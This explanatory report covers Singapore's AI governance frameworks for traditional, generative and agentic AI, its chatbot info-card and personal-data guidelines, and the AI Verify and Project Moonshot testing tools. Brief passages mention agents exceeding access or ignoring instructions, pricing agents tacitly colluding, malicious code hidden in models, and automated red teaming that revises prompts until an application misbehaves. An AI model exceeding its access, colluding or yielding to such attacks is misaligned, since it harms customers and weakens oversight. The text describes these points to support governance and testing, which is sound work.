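# Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework and its generative AI edition

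## What the frameworks are, and how they guide an organisation that deploys AI

The Model AI Governance Framework is a series of voluntary guidance documents from the government of Singapore on how organisations can use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. The agencies behind it are the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the country's digital sector, and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which regulates data protection. The two are legally one body, because the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 gives IMDA the commission's role.

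The series grew out of PDPC's *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (June 2018). Conventus Law (2018) reported that the regulator wanted governance to be "light-touch". IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018) announced an advisory council to discuss the paper. PDPC then adapted the paper into the first edition of the framework, which it released on 23 January 2019 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. It released the second edition (the 2020 Framework) there on 21 January 2020.

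The guidance is voluntary, so an organisation faces no penalty for ignoring it. An organisation that follows it must still obey every existing law, including sector rules such as those for finance and health care, but gains evidence that its data practices are accountable.

Two further editions cover newer technology. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), or Generative AI Framework, covers models that produce text, images or other media, and is written for governments and the whole industry. In January 2026 IMDA issued an edition for AI agents, which are systems that plan and take a series of actions to reach a user's goal. IMDA updated this Agentic Framework in May 2026. Like the 2020 Framework, it is written for organisations that deploy AI.

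### The 2020 Framework

PDPC wrote the 2020 Framework for companies that deploy traditional AI at scale. Traditional AI means models that predict or classify from past data. A typical reader is a bank that uses a credit-scoring model to screen loan applications. The Framework is not intended for a firm that updates its office software and finds AI among the new features. It discusses the vendor that builds the model mainly as someone the deploying firm should question about training data, variables and safeguards against bias.

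Two principles underlie PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). Organisations that use AI in decisions should make the decision process explainable, transparent and fair. AI should also be human-centric, which for PDPC means that people's interests, including their well-being and safety, come first in design and use. PDPC concedes that nobody can achieve perfect explainability, transparency or fairness, and asks firms to come as close as they can. It claims no originality for the principles. An annex compiles twelve from existing sources, among them the OECD and the engineers' association IEEE, and the guidance does not take up all of them. PDPC sees its own contribution in turning principles into practices that a firm can adopt, in four areas:

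- internal governance structures and measures, which settle who in the firm answers for AI and how its risks enter ordinary risk management
- the level of human involvement in decisions that AI makes or supports
- operations management, which covers the data and the models
- stakeholder interaction and communication, chiefly what the firm tells its customers

One example of internal governance that PDPC describes is Mastercard's. The company scores each proposed use of AI for risk at the outset. High-risk proposals go to a Governance Council, where the chief data officer and the chief privacy officer check that the purpose is ethical and the data is suitable for it. Low-risk proposals go straight to model development.

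Most of this structure dates from 2019. For the second edition, PDPC added company examples, renamed two of the four areas, explained more fully what a human supervisor does, and extended the list of measures for models. It also expanded the part on communicating with customers to cover regulators, business partners and staff.

PDPC softened its wording between the first edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) and the 2020 edition, but did not list this among its changes. In 2019 it wrote that organisations "should" provide general information on whether they use AI; in 2020 it "encouraged" them to do so. It also wrote in 2019 that they "should ensure" that a person can take control of a safety-critical system, a precaution it called "prudent" in 2020. Neither wording is binding, but the later one makes it harder for a firm to tell the least PDPC expects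 of it.

### Choosing the level of human involvement

The part on human involvement is the closest to a procedure. A firm first decides what it wants from AI, for instance more consistent decisions or lower costs, then uses its corporate values to weigh that against the risks. If a planned use departs from those values, PDPC wants the firm to do so consciously and record its reasons. The firm should also look for harm that appears only at group level. For example, if enough investors follow the same stock-recommending algorithm, they may all trade in the same direction and make the market more volatile.

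The firm then chooses among three arrangements:

- Human-in-the-loop: the AI only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts. A doctor may consult an AI system about an unfamiliar condition but makes the diagnosis personally. The system has to give the doctor enough to judge by, such as the factors it used and their weights.
- Human-over-the-loop: the AI operates while a person supervises and can take over if the model fails or something unexpected happens. PDPC's example is satellite navigation, where the driver picks among routes and can change the settings on the way.
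- Human-out-of-the-loop: the AI decides and acts, and nobody can override it. Automatic product recommendations work like this.

To choose, the firm estimates how likely a decision is to harm a person or an organisation, and how severe the harm would be. PDPC arranges the two estimates in a four-cell matrix, from low severity and low probability to high severity and high probability. The firm has to define "harm" for itself, because the harm from a hospital misdiagnosing a patient is very different from the harm from a clothes shop recommending the wrong shirt.

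PDPC illustrates the matrix with an online retailer that wants to automate food recommendations using customers' browsing and purchase histories. The harm in this case is a recommendation that doesn't meet the customer's needs. Its severity is low because the customer still decides whether to buy. Its probability may be high or low, depending on how good the system is. PDPC concludes that no human needs to be involved, but advises the retailer to review that choice regularly.

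The result depends heavily on how the retailer defined harm. In the first edition, PDPC added that the system might keep promoting sugary drinks to certain people, and that the retailer should adjust it because diabetes was a growing concern. That is a harm to health, and shoppers' freedom to decline the drinks does not remove it. The 2020 text keeps the advice to review but drops the sugary drinks example, which was the only hint that the first definition of harm might be too narrow.

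In a footnote, PDPC lists further considerations besides probability and severity: the nature of the harm (physical or intangible), whether it can be reversed and recourse obtained, and whether human involvement is feasible. Feasibility was a major reason that Grab, a Singapore-based ride-hailing company, took humans out of the loop when using AI to match drivers with passengers. Grab makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute, too many for staff to review. It also judged that a poor allocation does little or no harm to life. Instead of reviewing each allocation, it continuously reviews the model's performance. This reasoning holds for passengers' safety, but PDPC's account does not mention drivers' earnings, which a skewed allocation could reduce.

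Both examples sit in the low-severity half of the matrix, where the choice is easy and probability hardly matters. PDPC assigns no arrangement to the high-severity half. Suade Labs, which sells regulatory reporting software to financial institutions, reasoned that it needed a human in the loop because a wrong recommendation would be costly and interpreting the results takes expertise. Yet PDPC describes a human in the loop as impractical for driverless vehicles and unfeasible in high-speed financial trading, where mistakes can be very serious. It does not say how to weigh the severity of harm against the feasibility of human control. For safety-critical systems, it advises that a person should be able to take control, or that the system should shut down safely where human control is impossible. It offers no separate advice for harm that is severe but rare.

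The *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), which the World Economic Forum prepared with the Singapore agencies, fills part of the gap. It describes a workable way to keep a human over the loop, in which a firm sets a threshold of statistical confidence and has staff review any result that falls below it. The guide also lets firms consider their appetite for risk, the cost of manual review and the smoothness of the customer's experience. These are ordinary business concerns, but a firm could use them to justify removing human review where the people affected would want it, which fits poorly with the human-centric principle.

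### Data, models and customers

PDPC asks firms to know where each dataset came from and how it has changed since, to check its quality, and to look for bias. Selection bias arises when the data do not represent the conditions in which the model will be used, as when a face recognition system trained only on Asian faces is used in a mixed population. Measurement bias comes from the device that collects the data, such as a camera with a faulty colour setting.

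The hiring-technology company pymetrics tests its models against the "four-fifths rule" from US employment practice, which requires the selection rate for any protected group to be at least 80% of the majority group's rate. If 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women apply and the model selects 50 of the men, it must select at least 40 of the women. The company deploys only models that pass, and tests their decisions again on real applicants.

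PDPC accepts that a firm may be unable to afford even the most essential measures for every algorithm. The firm should first find the features that affect people most, and then ask which measures would do most to build trust. PDPC ranks the measures roughly by cost:

| Measure | What the firm does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Explains how the model reaches a prediction, or how predictions enter the decision | Normal part of deployment |
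| Repeatability | Checks that the same scenario produces the same result | Normal part of deployment where the model is hard to explain |
| Robustness | Tests how the system copes with faulty or unexpected input | Normal part of deployment |
| Regular tuning | Refreshes the model as customers' behaviour changes | Normal part of deployment |
| Reproducibility | Enables an independent team to obtain the same results from its documentation | Where the risk warrants the cost |
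| Traceability | Documents decisions, and the data and processes behind them, in understandable form | Where the risk warrants the cost |
| Auditability | Keeps the system ready for internal or external auditors | Where the risk warrants the cost |

PDPC acknowledges that repeatability is a weak substitute for explanation, because a model can make the same unfair decision every time. It therefore suggests a stricter version of the test, in which the firm changes a sensitive attribute in the input, such as race or gender, and checks that the decision stays the same. PDPC reserves full algorithm audits, in which experts establish how an algorithm operates, for cases where a regulator demands one.

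An explanation need not be technical. A rejected borrower may learn more from hearing that a debt 15% lower would have led to approval than from a description of the model's logic. Firms may withhold some information, such as details of a fraud detector that criminals could exploit.

PDPC also encourages firms to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, and to give people a way to request a review of decisions that materially affect them. If AI made the decision entirely on its own, PDPC considers it reasonable to offer review by a human. Firms decide whether to let customers opt out of AI, after weighing the risk to customers against the cost and complexity of running a parallel process.

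### The self-assessment guide, the use cases and the omissions

The companion guide, subtitled *Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organizations*, turns the framework into questions that a firm answers about itself. Over 60 organisations contributed to it. The questions start with the purpose of the AI system and then follow the framework's four areas. A firm considers, for example, whether it has assessed the probability and severity of harm to the people affected, whether staff who notice a problem can find the right person to tell, and whether it tested the model on different demographic groups. Each question or group of questions comes with practices to consider. The World Economic Forum warns firms not to try to implement all of them, and marks some questions as relevant only in limited scenarios. A firm can use the guide to find gaps in its own governance, but outsiders learn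 only what the firm chooses to report.

PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases* gives longer worked cases. Its first volume, released with the 2020 Framework, covers the banks DBS and HSBC, the card company Visa and the drug maker MSD, among others. The second volume, released on 15 October 2020, includes Google, Microsoft and the city of Darwin. The cases show that very different organisations could fit their practices to the framework. But they come only from organisations willing to serve as illustrations, so they don't indicate how common such practices are.

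In the 2020 Framework, PDPC deliberately leaves aside legal liability, intellectual property, and social issues such as employment, competition and unequal access to AI. It also excludes the risk that a cyber-attack causes catastrophic failure at a firm that depends heavily on AI. A firm can therefore follow every recommendation and still not know who is legally liable when its system injures someone.

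### The Agentic Framework

The 2020 procedure assumes a decision that a human can approve, supervise or leave alone. AI agents complicate this because one request can lead to many actions, some trivial and some irreversible. Singapore launched version 1.0 of its framework for agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) presented it as building on the 2020 guidance. The framework has four dimensions: assessing and bounding the risks upfront, making humans meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls and processes, and enabling end-users to act responsibly.

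Constant human oversight of agents becomes impractical at scale, according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Agents act too fast for people to catch every unauthorised step in time. Reviewers tire of alerts when they face a stream of requests. They also come to over-trust a system that has worked well so far, which is known as automation bias. IMDA therefore advises firms to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before a payment or a permanent deletion, or when an agent tries to access a database outside its task.

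Limits on access reduce what an agent can do between checkpoints. IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data its task requires, and enforcing this with access controls because an agent may not follow a written instruction. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

Version 1.5, dated 20 May 2026, incorporates feedback from over 60 companies. IMDA expanded it to cover risks that arise when several agents interact. For example, a customer support agent may offer refunds that a revenue protection agent blocks, and pricing agents at rival firms may converge on higher prices without being told to collude. IMDA also added advice on checking human reviewers, who may be rubber-stamping if they almost never reject an action or if they approve actions within moments.

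The new version also added case studies. One describes Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore, which built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of request on the severity of a mistake, the reversibility of the action and the feasibility of human review. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier. The agent resolves these with the user, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

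Dayos's questions closely match the 2020 Framework, but they place reversibility and feasibility, which PDPC had put in a footnote, alongside severity and leave probability out of the scoring. IMDA reports that the change saved Dayos $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no error rate for the requests that the agent resolves without an engineer.

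## The nine dimensions of the generative AI framework

A firm that uses generative AI often builds its product on a model that another company trained, so it controls only part of how the product behaves. The Generative AI Framework therefore addresses model developers and governments as well as firms that deploy AI. The most detailed of its nine dimensions are accountability, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, and content provenance. The other five cover data, testing and assurance, security, research on safety and alignment, and AI for public good. Many of its suggestions require action by a government or a whole industry, so a single firm cannot use it as a checklist.

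IMDA wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* with its not-for-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains Singapore's AI testing tools. In June 2023, the two bodies and the company Aicadium published a discussion paper on the risks of generative AI, such as hallucination (false output that sounds confident) and copyright infringement. They released a draft framework on 16 January 2024. The consultation ran until 15 March, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners in *Singapore announces proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024). The final version came out on 30 May 2024.

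The final framework kept all nine dimensions and most of the draft's wording after the consultation. AGORA's archived copy of the draft, *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), lacks several passages that appear in the final text. IMDA and the Foundation added advice to monitor AI systems, so that developers notice malfunctions before users do, and to fit AI incident reports into existing reporting regimes. They suggested that developers of customised or advanced models might disclose more than a common baseline. They also acknowledged that technical labels for AI-generated content will probably need to be backed by enforcement. In the final text they ask slightly more of companies than they did in the draft, but none of the additions is mandatory.

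An invented case illustrates the four most detailed dimensions. A bank in Singapore runs a customer chatbot built on another company's model. A retired customer asks where to put her savings. The chatbot recommends one of the bank's investment products and wrongly says she can withdraw the money at any time. She invests, but two months later she needs the money and has to pay a large exit charge.

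### Accountability

IMDA and the Foundation propose that responsibility should depend on control, so that whoever is able to protect users has to act. They borrow this approach from cloud computing, where a provider such as Amazon Web Services runs the infrastructure and its customers run applications on it. A written "shared responsibility" model explains which security measures each side takes. The Generative AI Framework would extend this from security to other kinds of safety, and from cloud providers to model developers and application deployers. It uses "application deployer" for both the company that builds a product and the company that offers it to the public.

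The division of responsibility depends on the type of model. A deployer has more control over an open-weights model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, than over one that stays on the developer's servers. The deployer therefore also has more responsibility, such as downloading the model from a reputable platform to reduce the risk of getting a copy that someone has tampered with.

In the invented case, the chatbot may have taken its false statement from an outdated product sheet that the bank supplied, in which case the bank controlled the cause. But if the sheet was correct and the model made the statement up, both companies had some control. The developer influences how often its model hallucinates, while the bank chose to let the chatbot discuss investments and could have filtered its answers. The text has no rule for dividing responsibility between them. A footnote leaves the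 details for the industry to work out gradually, and IMDA and the Foundation suggest that model developers lead the effort because they know their models best. But developers also stand to gain by shifting responsibility onto deployers, and the text includes no check on that.

For harm that a prior allocation does not cover, IMDA and the Foundation consider three safety nets:

- Indemnities, in which a developer agrees to cover certain claims. Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already did this for some risks in 2024, such as third-party copyright claims.
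- Updated liability law. The text cites two EU directives, then in preparation, that aimed to make it easier for people to prove that an AI product had harmed them.
- No-fault insurance, which pays whoever is to blame, as some American motor insurance does. IMDA and the Foundation say only that this deserves further study.

None of these would yet compensate the bank's customer. A copyright indemnity is irrelevant to her loss, and the other two are ideas for governments to consider. Her claim would depend on her contract with the bank and on existing law.

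### Trusted development and deployment

IMDA and the Foundation leave the choice of safety measures to companies but describe several that were becoming common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgments of a model's answers are used to train a second model to predict their preferences. The second model then helps to train the first. Filters can block harmful requests and answers. Retrieval-augmented generation connects a model to outside documents so that it can draw facts from a trusted source. Companies should also assess the risks of the particular use. A bank that did so would presumably treat questions about investments more cautiously than questions about opening hours, and might pass investment questions to staff.

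Companies should then disclose what they have done, much as a food label lists ingredients. The Generative AI Framework suggests seven items:

- the types of training data, and how the developer processed them
- the training infrastructure and, where possible, its environmental impact
- the evaluations carried out and their main results
- safety measures, such as corrections for bias
- known risks and limitations, and steps to address them
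- the intended use
- how the company will use and protect users' data

A standard list would let a deployer compare models before choosing one. The bank might have learned from the label that the developer had not intended its model for financial advice. But the label would not have shown how well the finished chatbot performed, because the bank added its own instructions and documents. The model's test results would also have had limited value, since IMDA and the Foundation judge that current testing methods "still fall far short" of a robust assessment. They expect deployers to run tests suited to their own field. They also suggest that some sectors may need mandatory accuracy thresholds for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, but don't say whether financial advice is one of those uses.

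The framework also leaves open how much detail the label should include. Companies may withhold proprietary information, and IMDA and the Foundation hope that the industry will agree on a baseline, perhaps with help from governments or third parties. They want developers to tell governments more about models that may pose high risks, such as advanced models with national security implications. Policymakers could set risk thresholds above which extra oversight would apply, but the framework doesn't propose a threshold or a way to measure one. The bank's chatbot would probably fall below any such threshold, because the harm came from how the bank used the model and did not require an especially powerful one.

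### Incident reporting

The proposals on incidents come largely from cybersecurity. Software companies invite outside researchers, sometimes with the offer of a reward, to look for flaws before anyone exploits them. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it and gives the company time to fix it, typically 90 days. The company then publishes the flaw and credits the researcher. IMDA and the Foundation suggest that AI developers open similar channels for reporting safety flaws. In the bank's case, a researcher might have noticed that the chatbot described locked-in products as easy to leave, and the bank could have corrected this before the customer asked her question.

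The analogy with software is imperfect because a model's answers vary. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code and confirm that the fault is gone, but a fix to a model that works for one wording of a question may fail for another. IMDA and the Foundation acknowledge in their discussion of security that this variability makes traditional evaluation harder, but they do not adapt the 90-day procedure to it.

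A company needs an internal process to report and remedy harm after it occurs. Depending on the impact and on how far AI was involved, the company may also have to notify the public and the government. The Generative AI Framework suggests reporting to a trusted body that shares information across the industry, as cybersecurity firms already do, and to the authorities where the law requires it. Reporting should be proportionate, so the definition of a "severe AI incident" is crucial. IMDA and the Foundation do not define the term, but they point to the OECD's work on definitions and to the EU AI Act as a reference for legal reporting requirements.

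One customer's exit charge might fall below any sensible reporting threshold. If the chatbot gave thousands of customers the same answer, the total loss could be serious, but the framework doesn't say whether to count such cases together. It also doesn't say whether the bank or the model developer should report them. The developer is better placed to spot the same fault at several banks, but only if the banks tell it what went wrong.

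### Content provenance

Content provenance is information about where content came from and how it has changed. Digital watermarking hides a signal in the content. For an image, one algorithm inserts an invisible mark and another scans for it. Google DeepMind's SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature are examples. When the framework came out, only the company that had inserted a watermark could read it, because the industry lacked a common standard. Cryptographic provenance keeps a protected record of the content's origin and later edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose backers include Adobe and Microsoft, is developing an open standard for such records.

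IMDA and the Foundation list serious weaknesses in both techniques. Many tools for creating, editing or displaying content may not support them in the near future. People can remove the information with online tools, and some platforms remove it when a user uploads a file. Few consumers understand the labels. Malicious actors will find ways around the techniques, or use them to make false content look authentic.

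The Generative AI Framework recommends that publishers, including social media platforms, browsers and media outlets, display provenance details. It also recommends standard categories of edits, because viewers may react differently to a wholly generated image than to a photograph with minor AI retouching. The final text mentions enforcement but does not specify what would be enforced or by whom.

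A provenance label would have helped the bank's customer little, because she already knew that the answer came from the bank's chatbot and the label would not have improved the advice. Labels are also less mature for text than for images, video and audio. They would be more useful if a fraudster circulated a fake video of the bank's chief executive recommending the product. Even then, a missing label would be only weak evidence that the video was fake, because many genuine videos would lack one too.

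### The other five dimensions

On data, IMDA and the Foundation ask regulators to explain how existing personal data law applies to generative AI, and ask developers to check the quality of their training data. They recommend dialogue on copyright without taking a side. Copyright owners want payment, licensing and a right to opt out of legal exceptions for machine learning, while others argue that training does not copy the creative expression in a work.

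For testing and assurance, IMDA and the Foundation want third parties to test AI systems by common methods so that results are comparable. They suggest that these testers could eventually be accredited.

IMDA and the Foundation advise designing security into every stage of development. Existing controls such as firewalls restrict communication to expected forms, so they work poorly for a system that accepts whatever a user types. The two organizations also call for new tools, including filters for unsafe prompts and forensic tools that can find malicious code hidden in a model.

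On safety and alignment research, IMDA and the Foundation acknowledge that current techniques do not address every risk. They call for more work on training models to follow human intentions and on detecting dangerous abilities such as autonomous replication. AI companies do most of this research, so IMDA and the Foundation welcome the public institutes set up in Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, and urge countries to cooperate.

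AI for public good covers the benefits that governments and companies should pursue, including better public services, training for workers whose jobs change, and wider access to AI, especially for small firms. Under the framework, companies should also measure the carbon footprint of generative AI and develop more efficient hardware.

### The Chatbot Info Card

IMDA and the Foundation presented the 2024 text as a first step towards more detailed guidelines, two sets of which appeared on 20 July 2026. One of them, IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, adapts the food label for consumers. The 2024 list mostly describes a model, which helps companies choose one, while the new "chatbot info card" describes a finished chatbot to its users. The card covers what the chatbot can and cannot do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data and how to report a problem.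 The guidelines apply to chatbots for customers or the public, but not to those that only a company's own staff use.

The guidelines are voluntary, but IMDA "strongly" encourages deployers to meet a minimum. The card should include at least one substantive statement on each of the four subjects. A warning that the chatbot can make factual errors and that users should verify its answers before important decisions counts as substantive, while "We take safety seriously" does not. On first use, the chatbot should show a short safety statement and a link to the card, which should remain easy to reach afterwards. Deployers should also update the card when a change significantly affects the chatbot's abilities or safety, such as a switch to a different model.

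IMDA reasons that users expect answers from the deployer first, so in the invented case the bank has the main responsibility for being transparent with the customer, and the model developer should give the bank the information it needs. The bank has to disclose only what is reasonably available to it and need not vouch for the developer's internal safety tests. IMDA counts financial advice as a high-risk use and suggests using a card to explain whether the chatbot handles such questions differently, for instance by referring users to a professional. Such a card might have prompted the customer to speak to someone before moving her savings, but it would not determine who pays for her loss.

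Deployers may describe how well their safeguards work without publishing test scores. IMDA thinks universal safety thresholds may be impractical because risks vary so widely, and wants the public to hold deployers to their own stated commitments. This gives a cautious bank a reason to promise little. The cards may also lack a common measure for customers who want to compare two banks' chatbots.

Google, Meta and the Singapore banks DBS and OCBC were among those that intended to use the guidelines "as a reference" over the next 12 months, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026), which cited IMDA. A report on Singapore Law Watch made the stronger claim that they would roll out their own cards in that time. It added that DBS's chatbots already tell users that they are dealing with generative AI and offer a human operator.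 The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, also supports the guidelines, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

### Personal data and the remaining gaps

PDPC (2026) issued the other set, the *Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI*, on the same day. These are advisory too, but they interpret a binding law, the Personal Data Protection Act. In *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development*, the law firm network Rajah & Tann Asia expects the guidelines to play a key role in assessing whether an organisation has breached the Act.

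Developers may collect personal data from openly accessible web pages without consent. For pages behind a barrier such as a paywall or login, they must first judge whether the data is still publicly available. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026) lists the relevant factors: the purpose and effect of the barrier, the steps needed to pass it, and whether the data is freely accessible elsewhere. A developer that relies on a debatable judgment must record its reasons and show them to PDPC on request. PDPC advises people who put personal data online to set up barriers if they do not want developers to scrape it, though this is little help to people whose details someone else has posted.

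Stricter rules apply to data a company gathers from its own users. Unless an exception applies, the company needs their consent to train a model on it, and must tell them explicitly that it will use the data to develop AI. A notice that mentions only "new product development" is too vague for large-scale training, according to a separate briefing by Baker McKenzie (2026). So if the bank in the invented case needed consent to train its chatbot on customers' conversations, it could not rely on such a notice.

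The guidelines also separate two roles that the 2024 text had combined. A system provider builds the product, and a system deployer uses it or offers it to others. The deployer bears primary responsibility for ensuring that the system meets its obligations under the Act, even if it bought the system from someone else. For personal data, PDPC has thus allocated responsibility, a step that IMDA and the Foundation had only recommended in 2024. If the chatbot had relied on a wrong record of the customer's age, she could therefore ask the bank to correct it. The correction is simpler if the record is in a database that the chatbot consults than if a model was trained on it. Rahmat Lim & Partners report that, in the second case, PDPC encourages companies to remove the error from their datasets before any future training and to consider filtering the model's output in the meantime.

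The info card is a small step towards handling incidents, because it lists where users can complain and how the deployer will respond. In the chatbot guidelines, IMDA does not define a severe incident or say when a deployer should pass a complaint to the government. On 28 July 2026, IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore advised individuals to verify AI-generated content before relying on it or sharing it (Baker McKenzie, 2026). That advice may make readers more careful, but it does not give them the provenance details that publishers would display under the 2024 text.

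## How AI systems are tested under AI Verify and later programmes

The 2020 Framework and the Generative AI Framework both ask firms to test their AI systems, but neither includes the software to do so. Singapore provides testing tools separately. The oldest, AI Verify, combines a checklist of good practice with a toolkit that runs tests on a model. IMDA and PDPC launched it as a trial version for traditional AI in May 2022 and released it as open source in June 2023. In May 2025, IMDA extended the checklist to generative AI.

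### The checklist

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* groups the checklist under 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being. For each principle, the checklist lists outcomes, the processes that should produce them, and the evidence a firm should keep.

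One outcome under transparency is that users learn what the system is for and where its limits are. The matching process is to write an internal policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. A firm could therefore complete this check even if its staff ignore the policy, so an auditor would need other evidence that customers received the information.

The number of checks varies widely by principle, with 17 for safety, 15 for transparency and one for explainability. The web version has 106 checks, but the toolkit's documentation still gives the total as 85.

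### The technical tests

The toolkit also runs technical tests, but only for fairness, explainability and robustness. A firm loads a saved copy of its model and a set of test data, and the toolkit compares the model's inputs with its outputs without inspecting its code. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the toolkit handles models that work on tables of data or on images. The Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* lists three types of model: those that choose between two categories, those that choose among several, and those that predict a number.

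The explainability tests estimate how strongly each input, such as a borrower's income, affects the predictions. The robustness tests alter the inputs, for example by blurring images, and measure how much accuracy the model loses. The toolkit also offers eight fairness metrics for comparing groups. Four measure how often the model makes a particular kind of error, and the other four measure how often it is right.

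Suppose a bank tests a credit-scoring model on 100 men and 100 women whose loans have already ended. In each group, 80 people repaid and 20 defaulted. The model would have made these decisions:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 72 | 64 |
| Repaid, model rejects | 8 | 16 |
| Defaulted, model approves | 3 | 11 |
| Defaulted, model rejects | 17 | 9 |

The model approves 75 people in each group, so it would easily pass the four-fifths rule that pymetrics uses. False negative rate parity, one of the toolkit's metrics, instead compares how often the model rejects people who repaid. The model rejects 8 of the 80 men who repaid (10%) and 16 of the 80 women (20%), so a creditworthy woman is twice as likely to be turned away as a creditworthy man.

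The false positive rate, which is the share of defaulters the model approves, differs in the other direction, at 15% for men and 55% for women. The model is worse at telling good risks from bad ones among women, which the equal approval rates don't show.

The bank must itself decide whether a ten-percentage-point gap is acceptable. The Foundation describes the toolkit's final output as a summary of how the system aligns with the framework, not a certificate. Tech Jack Solutions, a secondary source, reports that AI Verify gives no pass or fail grades.

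The firm can also choose what goes in the report. The AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* describes a blank canvas on which a firm places items such as a bar chart of fairness metrics or a pie chart of completed safety checks. These choices determine which tests the firm needs to run. Ready-made templates specify the layout, tests and checks. A reader learns more from a report that follows a template, because a firm that designs its own could leave out a metric on which its model does badly.

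### The AI Verify Foundation

IMDA set up a subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, in June 2023 to develop the tools with outside help. The Foundation had about 200 member organisations by May 2025. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the premier members as Amazon Web Services, Dell, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce. Most of these companies sell AI systems or the computing services behind them, and Resaro sells AI testing.

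### Tools for language models

The toolkit's tests compare a model's output with a known right answer, such as whether a loan was repaid. Chatbots are harder to test this way because they can answer a question well in many different ways, and may answer differently when asked again. In October 2023, IMDA and the Foundation published a draft catalogue of evaluations for large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. It sorted existing tests by type and proposed a minimum set of safety tests for a model to undergo before release. The law firm Bird & Bird described the catalogue's aim as a baseline standard.

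After the catalogue, the AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for testing language models and the applications built on them, in May 2024. The Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* describes the first steps, in which the user selects an application or a model, enters the access key that lets Moonshot send it prompts, and picks a test.

If the user picks a benchmark, Moonshot sends the application a fixed set of prompts and scores the replies. One sample question is whether it is true that nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. The application should answer "false" because nasi lemak is a Malay dish. A simple rule can mark that answer. Moonshot can use a second language model to score open-ended replies.

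Red teaming is less predictable than benchmarking. In the automated form, an attacking model writes a prompt, scores the reply and revises the prompt until the application misbehaves or the attempts run out. This can expose weaknesses that nobody thought to test for in a benchmark.

An application that refuses every request produces no harmful content but is useless, so testers should also check the refusal rate. Small samples also make scores uncertain. If an application answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%. The Foundation advises users to report such ranges and to read the failures.

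Moonshot can test a bare model or a finished application, and the two kinds of test measure different things. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and its counterparts abroad test the underlying models. The institute's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”* describes their joint tests of how models acting as agents handled sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. In late 2024, IMDA ran a red teaming exercise on language models with experts from nine Asian countries, who found cultural bias in everyday use, most often about gender.

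A deployer can learn something about the model it is buying from such results, but only a test of the finished application covers the deployer's own changes. For instance, further training can weaken the developer's safeguards.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

IMDA and the Foundation launched a pilot in February 2025 to find out how such tests work in practice. It paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other jurisdictions. The applications spanned ten industries, including banking, health care and technology. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and someone other than its builder or deployer had to test it.

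Twelve of the 17 applications served an organisation's own staff, and 12 had a human in the loop. Most summarised documents or retrieved information from them, so inaccuracy was the most common concern, ahead of breaches of sector rules and unsafe content. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) found that testers seldom used ready-made benchmarks, except to check content safety in public-facing applications. A general benchmark could not show whether a bank's assistant had read the bank's own documents correctly. Testers mostly wrote questions for each application, and many also used red teaming or simulated unusual situations. At Changi Airport, for example, Guardrails AI invented types of traveller and generated many questions they might ask the airport's chatbot.

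The main difficulty was finding suitable test data, which 13 of the 17 pairs reported. Five had trouble with the speed or reliability of their connection to the application, and five with confidentiality or security restrictions. Three could not get consistent results because the application answered the same question differently each time. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total, much of it deciding what to test. Most ran only a few hundred test cases.

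The Foundation drew four recommendations from this:

- Decide early which risks matter for the particular application.
- Expect to create test data, because nobody has the right set to hand.
- Test the steps inside an application as well as its final answer.
- Use language models as judges, but have human experts check their verdicts.

The last recommendation is a compromise between human and model judging. Human experts judge more reliably and know which errors matter, but they cannot read thousands of answers. A model can read that many, but it may share the faults of the application it is judging, especially if both use the same underlying model. A standard score for summaries may also give every fact equal weight, whereas a doctor would reject a colonoscopy summary that gave the wrong number of polyps.

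The pilot is good evidence about how firms test applications and where they struggle. It cannot show how many of the 17 applications were safe or whether testing improved them, because IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the test results.

### Testing a hospital's summaries

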